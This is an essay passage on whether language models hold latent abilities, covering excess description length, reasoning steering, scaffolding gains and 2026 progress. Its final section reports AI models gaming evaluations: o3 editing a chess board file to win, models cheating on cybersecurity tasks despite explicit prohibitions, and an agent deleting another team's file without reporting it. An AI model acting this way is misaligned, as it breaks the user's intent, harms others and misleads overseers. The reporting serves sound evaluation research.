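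A zero-shot test of a base model is often closer to the first case, as Llama 2's results on school mathematics show. Davinci's nine failures are therefore weak evidence that it lacked the abilities.

A model's failure at a task is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability if it is clearly attempting the task and several methods of elicitation have failed. Llama 2 failed to track shuffled objects even with examples or instruction tuning, which is decent evidence that it lacks this ability. The evidence would be stronger if step-by-step prompting and fine-tuning on the task had also failed.

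These experiments give no reason to assume that models have many dangerous abilities that the right prompt would reveal. In nearly all of them, the researchers had hidden the ability themselves or knew exactly what to look for, and no experiment uncovered a dangerous ability that nobody had suspected. The critic who predicted in 2023 that models had much stronger undiscovered abilities was right that ordinary prompts can miss a lot, but these experiments don't establish how much is left to find.

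## Telling a revealed ability from a newly taught one

Hofstätter and colleagues found fine-tuning the most reliable way to recover abilities they had deliberately hidden in models. But developers also use fine-tuning to teach models new abilities, so improvement after fine-tuning does not alone show whether the training revealed an ability or taught one.

A useful test for latent abilities must be able to show that an ability is absent. Almost any model gets better at almost any task with some training, so if every improvement after light training counted as a latent ability revealed, no experiment could show an absence, and calling an ability latent would mean very little.

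We usually judge whether a person already had an ability by how much teaching they needed. Someone who speaks fluent French after a weekend of practice almost certainly knew French already. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They measure excess description length (EDL), the amount of useful information, in bits, that a model takes from its training examples.

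### Counting the bits

A model assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question. Its loss in bits is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the probability it gave the right answer, so a higher probability means a smaller loss. A model guessing among four options gives the right one a probability of 25%, so its loss is 2 bits. At a probability of 87%, the loss is 0.2 bits.

To calculate EDL, researchers record the loss on each training example just before the model trains on it. They add up these losses and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

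EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first example before any training, ℓ₂ is the loss on the second example after training on the first, and so on. There are n examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on unseen test questions.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with an example. Alice has trained a model, and she wants Bob, who has the untrained version and the training questions, to end up with an identical copy. Sending him the parameters could take billions of bits, so she instead sends the right answers one at a time, and both train their copies on each answer before she sends the next. Answers that the model already expects take few bits to send and surprising ones take more, so the losses add up to the length of her whole message. Bob would need part of that message even if he had the finished model, because it is still unsure of some answers.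 The rest is information that the model has absorbed and can use on new questions.

Suppose two models start with a loss of 2.0 bits per example and finish with a loss of 0.2. The first trains on four examples, and its losses are 2.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 2.8 bits. The finished model's total loss on four new examples would be 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 bits, so its EDL is 2.8 − 0.8 = 2 bits. The second model improves evenly over 1,000 examples. Its average loss during training is 1.1 bits, for a total of about 1,100 bits. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 bits gives an EDL of about 900 bits.

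A zero-shot test could not have distinguished these models, because both scored at chance on four-option questions. They also performed equally well after training, but the second model needed 450 times as much information to reach that level.

Two bits are enough to choose one of four possibilities but far too few to describe a method for solving problems. The first model almost certainly had a method already, and the examples indicated which one to use. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", whose right answer could be "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example is enough to show which kind of answer the user wants. A single example can be enough even when the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". If a model assigns equal probability to eight readings of a task, and only one of them implies "yes" to a certain question, then the answer "yes" has a loss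 of 3 bits and identifies the right reading.

A new ability often has many parts, and a model may have to see an example of each. So Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes as researchers train the same starting model on larger and larger sets. These are the figures for the two invented models, assuming that neither improves any further after reaching a loss of 0.2:

| Training examples | EDL per example, first model | EDL per example, second model |
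|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.09 |

For the first model, EDL per example only falls, because the first two examples supplied everything the model needed. For the second, it rises until the model has learned the task and then falls. Donoway and colleagues expect the same rise and fall when a task consists of many separate facts. If there are 100 facts and each example shows one at random, it peaks after about 180 examples, when the model has seen more than four-fifths of the facts.

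EDL also measures different kinds of examples in the same unit, bits. The answer to a four-option question supplies about 2 bits to a model that is guessing, and a whole program can supply hundreds. So the single program and the few hundred multiple-choice answers that unlocked password-locked models may have supplied fairly similar amounts of information.

### What can distort the count

A small EDL is little evidence that training revealed an ability unless the model has also improved. If the answers in the training data are random, a model can memorise them but will do no better on new questions, and its EDL will be close to zero. EDL will also be close to zero if the model was already doing the task before training.

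The total also depends on how researchers train the model. If they trained the first hypothetical model so cautiously that it took 100 examples to improve instead of two, its EDL would be about 90 bits instead of 2, even though it started with the same abilities. A large EDL is therefore weaker evidence of teaching than a small one is of eliciting. When a model improves greatly on very little information, we know that little was enough, but a model that used a lot might have needed less with a better training method.

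Learning the answer format can also distort the count. A model that has to write "The answer is 12" instead of "12" learns the format within a few examples, and this quick early improvement can hide slower learning of the task itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

There is also no total number of bits at which eliciting stops and teaching begins. Even 900 bits is only about 110 characters of plain text, or a fairly long sentence, so the second invented model must also have started with a great deal of relevant knowledge. EDL is better for comparing models or tasks under the same training method than for judging a single model.

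Donoway and colleagues stress that EDL does not show how a model makes its predictions. The model could have gained a real understanding of the task or just learned a statistical shortcut. So EDL can help show whether an ability was there before training, but it cannot determine whether that ability is reasoning, as in the older explanation, or extrapolation from training data, as Bonial and colleagues argue.

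### How little training can be enough

Researchers knew before EDL that fine-tuning often changes very little. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes experiments with RoBERTa, an early language model with hundreds of millions of parameters. Fine-tuning adjusted only 200 numbers, and a fixed random rule spread these adjustments over all the parameters. On one task, this was enough to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

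*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper from Donoway's group, reports even smaller numbers. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The researchers found the same pattern across several model families, sizes and kinds of task, including models trained to reason.

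This is strong evidence that the ability was already there, because a few parameters cannot hold much information. If each is a 32-bit number, 100 of them can store at most 3,200 bits, or about 400 characters of plain text, which is too little for a course in mathematics. Choosing the parameters at random adds no information about the task, because the choice doesn't depend on the task.

The result for 95% of the gap is less clear. By the same calculation, 10,000 parameters could hold about 40,000 characters, the length of a long book chapter. They probably hold far less in practice, but the storage limit no longer rules out that the ability was newly taught. "Up to half" also describes the best cases, and part of any such gap may arise because base models do not answer in the expected format. Recovering that part would reveal an ability, but a clearer prompt might have revealed it too.

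*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper, applies EDL to real models. It reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits of information, sometimes from a single example, can unlock a large part of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to a similar level took orders of magnitude more information. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

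Donoway and colleagues describe an experiment that largely answers the objection that this is circular, since the researchers may have called an ability "elicited" because it took few bits. They first taught models a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operators, so they knew the skill was present. They then trained the models on a task that required it. The models now needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information to learn the task, and the pattern changed from teaching to eliciting. When the researchers randomly shuffled the answers in the training data, EDL fell almost to zero, as it should.

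Developers often save money by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Donoway and colleagues also found that this method began to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per added parameter when the training revealed an ability, but only above 1 bit per parameter when it taught a new one. They do not yet have a theory that explains these thresholds.

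The experiments used models that were small by the standards of 2026, including Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a 1-billion-parameter model called TinyStories. None of the tasks was dangerous. The results show that EDL can distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one on ordinary tasks, and that eliciting can take very little training, but they do not show which harmful abilities could be elicited with so little.

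### Training models to reason

Developers train reasoning models in two main ways. Reinforcement learning makes whatever led to correct answers more likely, and distillation teaches a model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. Donoway and colleagues have so far developed EDL only for training on given answers, so it does not yet apply to reinforcement learning.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to make base models reason like their trained versions without changing any parameters. They first sorted a trained model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories by the model's internal activity. Such categories can include checking a result, going back to an earlier step or setting a smaller goal. For each category, they found a change to the base model's internal activity that pushed the model towards that kind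 of step.

They then had the base model solve problems while the trained model ran alongside it. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, they used the trained model's activity to determine the category of step and applied the corresponding change to the base model. If the base model could already carry out each kind of step and only needed to learn when to use it, this should recover most of the benefit of training.

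Across three mathematics tests, the steered base models recovered about 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning but only 11% of the gain from distillation. The 11% seems to include a model trained in both ways, because the four purely distilled models average about 8.5%. The clearest comparison is between two models that started from the same base, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. The accuracies are percentages:

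| Training | Test | Base model | Steered base model | Trained model | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K, school mathematics | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH500, harder problems | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Distillation | GSM8K, school mathematics | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32% |
| Distillation | MATH500, harder problems | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

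The trained models performed about equally well, so more effective training alone does not explain the difference. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new ones. This makes sense because reinforcement learning builds on the model's own attempts, whereas distillation can train it on steps it would never have produced on its own.

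The steering's success depended on both the choice of category and the learned changes. Venhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, for which the full method recovered about 77% of the gain. When they applied a random category, recovery fell to 20–28%. When they replaced the learned changes with random ones of the same size, the base models did worse than with no steering.

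But the easier test and the two smallest models raise the 76% average considerably. On the two harder tests, the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters recovered only about half of the gain. The other half could come from new skills, or from old ones that a dozen or so categories describe too crudely.

It is also hard to tell how much of the success is due to the base model, because the trained model guided it throughout. Venhoff and colleagues argue that they steered too little of the text to dictate correct answers, only about 5% to 12% for the models trained by reinforcement learning. This is not so obvious if we count the information the steering could carry. A choice among 15 categories can convey almost 4 bits, so fifty such choices in a solution of 500 tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time) could convey almost 200 bits. A three-digit answer needs only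 about 10. It is hard to see how such general pushes could spell out an answer, but they could pass on a good deal of the trained model's skill in choosing the next step.

Balasubramanian and colleagues avoided this problem by steering a model in the same way on every question. They compared the internal activity of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after its developers trained it further. Translating the average difference into a change for the 14-billion-parameter base model raised that model's score on a mathematics exam from 61.1% to 71.3%. The developers' own trained version of the larger model scored 67.8%. A fixed change cannot contain advice about a particular question, so most of the skill must already have been in the larger base model.

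The low figures for distillation are harder to interpret, because distillation may have taught new kinds of reasoning, or the researchers may have failed to find the right changes for kinds the base model already had. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Recovery was close to zero for the two smallest distilled models and about 15% to 20% for the two largest, which fits their suggestion that larger base models already have more of the reasoning that distillation teaches.

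### Can reinforcement learning create a new skill?

Researchers disagree about this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, describe both sides and argue that it can.

The argument against reinforcement learning teaching new abilities is that a model must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reward, so the training can only strengthen what the model can already do. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that gave models many tries at each problem, before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems within a few tries, but the original models solved more within many. This suggests that the training made some solutions more reliable and others harder to reach, without adding new ones.

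Wang and colleagues reply that a model can learn the parts of a problem separately. They invented tasks that were unlikely to be in any training data, including one loosely based on the Enigma cipher machine. In that task, letters stand for numbers from 0 to 25, and the model adds them in pairs, starting again from A after Z, so combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations.

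Before this training, the models failed some of the longer problems in all 128 attempts. Afterwards, they solved 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. The models had never practised a problem with more than one operation.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way success rates multiply over several steps. If training raises the success rate on each of five steps from 30% to 70%, success on the whole problem rises from about 0.24% to about 17%. In their tests, single-step success rates predicted whole-problem success fairly well, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96.

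The claim that the ability was absent beforehand is the weak point. A model with a success rate of 0.24% has about a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and a 99% chance in 2,000. Even a true success rate of 2% is consistent with 128 failures in a row. So these failures show that correct solutions were rare, but not that they were impossible. Some failures may also have been due to formatting, because the tests required an exact match inside a box.

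The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Wang and colleagues accept that the training may add no new knowledge, and their explanation requires the model to get some single steps right at the start. They call the result a new capability because the model can now combine those steps reliably. Someone who counts anything a model could do once in 2,000 attempts as a latent ability would call the same result elicitation.

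An ability that works once in 2,000 attempts is already useful to a user who can recognise a success, and training mainly reduces the number of attempts they need. If every mistake does serious harm or is hard to notice, training gives the user an ability they did not have before. Calling that ability latent would then make the original model look more dangerous than it was.

### What this means for the 2024 thesis

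If Bigoulaeva and colleagues are right that instruction tuning creates no fundamentally new capabilities, then most of a tuned model's abilities were already latent, in the usual sense of the word, in the base model, even where the base model failed a zero-shot test.

This is a problem for the 2024 argument, whose main evidence is how davinci performed without examples. Such tests greatly underestimate the abilities of base models if tuning adds little. If tuning adds a lot, davinci's failures are better evidence that it lacked the abilities, but then the claim that tuned models only use what was already there is false.

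Defenders of the in-context learning explanation could answer that a base model's only latent ability is a general skill at extrapolating from examples, not a hidden ability to reason or plan. The experiments on EDL and steering do not refute that. But a general skill that a little training can direct at many tasks is hardly more reassuring than a collection of separate ones. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, whereas teaching a new one takes more information, which is a higher and more predictable barrier.

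The thesis is probably too strong for some kinds of training. Distillation may well add new ways of reasoning. Even in the 2025 follow-up, the larger Llama 2 did far better on SNLI, the test of whether one sentence follows from another, after tuning that included SNLI than it did with examples in the prompt. Either the tuning taught the model something, or it brought out an ability that the examples could not. The losses during training could show which, though the final scores cannot. If most of the improvement came within the first few SNLI examples, the model probably had the ability already, and if it took thousands, the tuning probably taught it.

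## What tools, scaffolding and longer reasoning add

Developers can greatly improve a finished model without repeating its expensive main training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed such improvements and sorted them into five kinds. (Tom Davidson, who led the survey, is not the Davidson who studied function vectors.)

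Tools let a model do more than write text. Researchers fine-tuned a small model called Toolformer to use tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. When it writes a request to the calculator, the software around it calculates the answer and inserts it into the text, and the model continues from there.

Prompting methods include worked examples and requests to reason step by step.

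Scaffolding organises a model's work over many steps. AutoGPT, a popular program from 2023, had GPT-4 break a goal into smaller tasks, order them, save them and carry them out in a loop. A more elaborate scaffold called LATS has the model try several actions at each step, check the results (for instance, by running the code it wrote) and continue from the most promising one.

Another approach is to generate many answers and pick either the most common one or the one a second model rates highest. This helps when a right answer is easier to recognise than to produce.

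A model can generate its own training data. In one experiment, models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, then trained on the solutions that worked when a computer ran them.

### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare such different methods, Davidson and colleagues convert each improvement into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with some method, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C. A gain of 5 means the method helps as much on that test as training with five times the compute.

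One of their cases uses two versions of GPT-3, with 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Researchers had the smaller model write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, then trained a copy of it to predict which solutions were right. For each new problem, the smaller model wrote 100 solutions and the system submitted the one the copy rated highest.

This system, which used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, did better than the 175-billion-parameter version, which researchers had fine-tuned to give correct answers directly. OpenAI had trained both versions on the same amount of text, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their size, and the larger model had used about 26 times as much. The system's gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of more than 26.

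Training the copy took only about 0.05% of the compute used for the original training. But each answer took about 200 times as much compute as usual, because the system had to write 100 solutions and rate them all. That would be too expensive for a free chatbot with millions of users, but not for somebody who needs one good answer.

These are Davidson and colleagues' estimates for one example of each kind:

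| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per answer, compared with usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | From 1 (no gain) to more than 20, depending on the task | 0.1% | The same |
| Examples in the prompt | From about 2 to more than 26 | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Scaffolding (LATS) | More than 10 on short programming tasks | None | About 80 times |
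| Choosing among 100 answers | More than 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on self-written puzzles | More than 22 on programming puzzles | 0.04% | The same |

Most of the methods they surveyed had a gain of more than 5.

On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with examples in its prompt beat the 175-billion-parameter version without them. Removing the examples therefore lowered the larger model's score by more than the extra training compute, 26 times as much, had raised it. The loss was much smaller on two other tests, where adding examples helped only about as much as doubling the training compute. For their central result in 2024, Lu and colleagues also removed the examples from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model.

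All of these estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and people who invent a method tend to publish the tests on which it does well. A gain can also look enormous when larger models hardly improve on the test. Many of the gains are narrow. For example, Toolformer could call a translation system but showed no significant improvement at translation.

The most important newer method is training models to reason at length before they answer. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that this method improves performance as much as a roughly 10-fold increase in training compute would, with a range from 1 to 100. For example, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on a set of very hard science questions.

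For Anthropic's Claude models, the training itself and the longer thinking it made possible seemed to contribute about equally. Since the two effects multiply, each would be worth roughly a factor of three. These numbers are uncertain too, because Epoch AI had to guess which older model some of the reasoning models came from.

### How much the scaffold matters

Compute-equivalent gain does not measure the benefit of scaffolding well. A model without tools cannot browse the web or edit files however large it is, so no amount of training compute would match the improvement from giving it tools. Newer studies instead keep the model the same and change the scaffold.

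Changing the scaffold can change a model's score substantially. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports results from a public leaderboard that runs the same models in several scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a scaffold made for programming and 34% with a general-purpose one, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the same leaderboard in 2026 and found that switching scaffolds could, in the best cases, give the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. But a scaffold that helped one model sometimes hurt another. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a separate study by Starace in which the choice among three scaffolds changed a model's score by up to 28 percentage points.

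Other studies found that the choice of scaffold made little difference. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, is often asked whether its fairly simple scaffolds underestimate the models. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models, and found that neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor GPT-5 performed significantly better with them than with METR's. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), changing the scaffold moved the average score by about 3 points, while changing the model moved it by up to 12.7.

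These findings can be reconciled. A scaffold that suits a task badly can greatly lower a model's score, but once a model has a few well-chosen tools, more software may not help much. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% on a standard programming test, depending on the scaffold. On the same test, the later Opus 4.5 scored 77.6% with an elaborate scaffold and 76.8% with one of about 100 lines of code. *Beyond the Model* (2026) also finds that complex scaffolds generally help less as models improve, though the decline isn't smooth in every model family.

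However, developers have done most of this work for programming. *SpatialBench* (2025) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% on the analysis of spatial biology data with a basic scaffold, 48.1% with Anthropic's and 61.7% with one built for the field. A dangerous specialised task might be more like this analysis than like ordinary programming, and a test with a general scaffold would then miss a good deal of the model's ability.

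### Whose ability is it?

When a model uses a calculator to multiply two large numbers, the calculator does the multiplication, but the model has to recognize that the problem calls for it, enter the right numbers and use the result. Researchers can find out how much the model and the tool each contribute by changing one and keeping the other fixed, but *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that those who report gains from scaffolds seldom do this.

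Sometimes a model and its tools can together do something that neither can do alone. Davidson and colleagues describe a system that connected GPT-4 to the web and to laboratory robots. GPT-4 planned the experiments and the robots handled the liquids. Given a short request to make a substance such as ibuprofen, the system could look up a procedure, write the code for the robots and detect when its own code had failed.

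Somebody assessing risk needs to know what the whole system can make and who could put it together, and whether the chemistry was "in" the model matters little. Very few organisations can afford to train a leading model (computing for GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million), but connecting an existing model to new tools costs far less and sometimes needs no training. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend testing models with the best tools and methods available, and treating the results as a lower bound because somebody may later find better tools or methods.

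This reasoning can go too far. If the toolbox already contains a program that breaks into a certain computer, a model that runs the program has added almost nothing, and running it doesn't make the model a skilled hacker. The useful comparison is between what people can do with the tools alone and what they can do with the tools and the model.

Bonial and colleagues leave agents and tools out of their account because "additional state, feedback, and explicit computation can materially alter model capability". This is a reasonable scope for a theory about what models learn from text. They also say they hope to encourage work on systems that go beyond the limits of text-only models.

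But it concedes the most important point for safety, which is that a system built around a model need not share the model's limits. The University of Bath's announcement was about "ChatGPT and other large language models", and ChatGPT could already use many tools through plugins in 2023. The announcement was therefore reassuring people about a product that the theory only partly covered.

Longer reasoning is a different matter, because it needs no tools. Bonial and colleagues count "thinking models" among the models their account does cover.

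### The 2024 forecast in 2026

In 2024 the University of Bath thought complex reasoning skills "highly unlikely" to come "with growth".

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results from an unreleased model. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement or schedule, probably no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximate ones.

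In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards a proof for years. She complained that the paper was almost unreadable, but said it "invents a completely new bizarre code". Lean, a program that checks proofs, has certified the result.

OpenAI's model got its math results without elaborate scaffolding. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average at about three hours of ordinary computing per result, which rules out thousands of agents working at once. The model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so it was not mainly searching for exceptions to other people's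 conjectures.

The proof is complex reasoning in any ordinary sense. If it only extrapolates from earlier mathematics, as Bonial and colleagues might reply, then extrapolation can do much more than the 2024 forecast implied.

Progress on practical work has been just as striking. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, and reports the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. This "time horizon" was a little over two hours for GPT-5 in 2025. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, or two full working days.

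The tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR cautions that agents do worse on messier work, so a long time horizon does not mean a model can replace a professional. But debugging a complicated program for hours, where each fix exposes another fault, takes planning as well as reasoning.

Whether the 2024 forecast was wrong depends on what it meant by "growth". If it meant only larger models and more text, the results of 2026 don't refute it, because developers also changed how they trained and used the models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the forecast some support. It found that on three of four measures, reasoning models brought a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, which allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed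 no acceleration.

So making models bigger might never have produced these results on its own, or it might have taken much longer. Nobody knows, because no company spent those years doing only that.

The university's public conclusion that language models are safe had no such limit. The university also told users in its announcement that relying on a model for complex reasoning without explicit instruction was "likely to be a mistake". By 2026 that was poor advice, at least for mathematics. A user could state the Unique Games Conjecture in a prompt but could not give instructions for proving it, because nobody knew how to.

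Tayyar Madabushi's reason not to worry was that models lacked reasoning and planning. Models now have both to a considerable degree, so that reason no longer holds. These abilities alone do not show that models threaten humanity, since they can be used for harmless work such as proving theorems.

### How much of this anyone could have predicted

The overall pace of progress is fairly regular. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025, counting improvements made after the main training. The usual estimate for the decade before is a factor of about 3 per year, for the main training alone.

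METR has used the trend in its time horizons to judge how risky OpenAI's models might become over the following six months. But it said it could not rule out a break in the trend, for instance because of "an algorithmic breakthrough". Reasoning training had caused such a break on several measures.

Forecasts for particular tasks are much worse. Even after a year of reasoning models, Epoch AI found it "hard to say in advance" how much reasoning would help on a given test. About a tenth of the tests it examined showed essentially no improvement. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers, so one can at least guess which tasks will benefit most.

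Mathematicians who followed AI closely had little warning of its progress in mathematics in 2026. In January, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto judged that models were at "about the level of a contest problem", though he thought people could get somewhat more out of them with some work. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* says this judgement was obsolete by May.

That month, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), the company found the result while evaluating the model.

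Litt may have been right about the models he knew, because the one that succeeded in May was not public. His case shows how quickly a new model can make an expert's judgement out of date, but it does not show that the older models had undiscovered abilities. How much undiscovered ability an existing model might have depends on how well people have already explored the task. METR's comparison suggests that better scaffolds would have improved Opus 4.5's performance on METR's programming tasks only slightly, while the biology results show that the same model had much more untapped ability in a field where fewer people had tried.

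Smooth improvement in average performance is not enough to support Lu and colleagues' argument from predictability. The model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture did so in response to a prompt, yet the proof astonished a specialist who had spent years on the problem. Developers can find such abilities before they release a model, as OpenAI did in May, but so far they have mostly had to find them by testing the model.

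## Whether models do only what their prompts ask

The University of Bath's announcement sought to reassure readers about the control of models as well as their abilities. In it, Tayyar Madabushi dismissed the fear that a model "will go away and do something completely unexpected". On this view, even a very capable model will not act on its own, because it uses its abilities only to follow its prompt.

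Whether models do only what their prompts ask depends on who writes the prompt, whether the prompt specifies the means as well as the goal, and whether training leaves a model with tendencies that no prompt asked for. The 2024 experiments used single questions and answers, so they can't resolve these issues, and most of the evidence comes from agents.

### The case for control

Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including many stories about liars, spies and rebellious machines. If a prompt reads like the opening of such a story, the model will probably continue it. An experimenter who pressures a model, gives it a secret and creates a chance to lie should not be very surprised when it lies. The experimenter may learn more from the lie about the prompt than about any aim of the model's own.

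In the October 2026 version of their paper, Bonial and colleagues write that many apparently strategic behaviours "can be induced by prompts that elicit particular priors" (expectations a model has learned in training). They therefore see less need to attribute intent or deception to models. This fits their claim that a model cannot gain agency through in-context learning.

A co-author of the 2024 paper had made the same point in the online discussion of the preprint. The co-author mentioned the impression that a prompted model might do something other than what the user requests, and cited the report *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* as an example. The co-author attributed the behavior in that report to careful prompt engineering, made possible by in-context learning, and not to an active attempt to deceive.

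The argument that models do only what their prompts ask is a fair warning about staged scenarios, and a single such scenario can't show that a model is generally deceptive. But the argument is about what causes the behaviour, and a user who relies on a model's false report is misled whatever the cause. The argument is also weaker for ordinary tasks, where nothing in the prompt suggests cheating or lying.

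### Requested goals and unrequested means

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a test by Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI. Palisade told models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won normally. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack the game in 36% of its runs.

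The prompt gave the models a goal without specifying how to reach it. Anyone who asks for a win at chess expects the player to follow the rules, so the models arguably did as they were told only in the literal sense that nobody had forbidden them to edit the file.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers other tests, cybersecurity exercises in which a model must find a hidden code while following explicit rules about what is in scope. No prompt told the models to cheat, yet every model in the analysis tried to at least some of the time. Some considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) had already described models that knew their cheating went against the user's intentions.

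A better prompt may stop models from cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this on 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks, with three versions of the prompt. The first did not mention cheating. The second told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The third listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

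The rate of cheating fell by about three quarters, from 33.0% with the first prompt to 8.5% with the strictest, which ruled it out. This supports the authors' view that prompts are a powerful means of control. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, despite a direct instruction not to. For four models, forbidding cheating made it more common.

Models may behave worse in cybersecurity exercises than in other work, because the exercises involve breaking into systems. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a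 way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one example, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store, and the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan tested 20 models. The table gives eight of the results, including three that a Ukrainian report on the tests lists for the Claude and Grok models (InternetUA, 2026).

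| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra on the same set of scenarios, so the prompts alone can't explain the difference. Some of the difference may come from capability, because a more capable model can complete more tasks without cheating. But AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating in its own tests, and concluded that how developers train a model matters a great deal.

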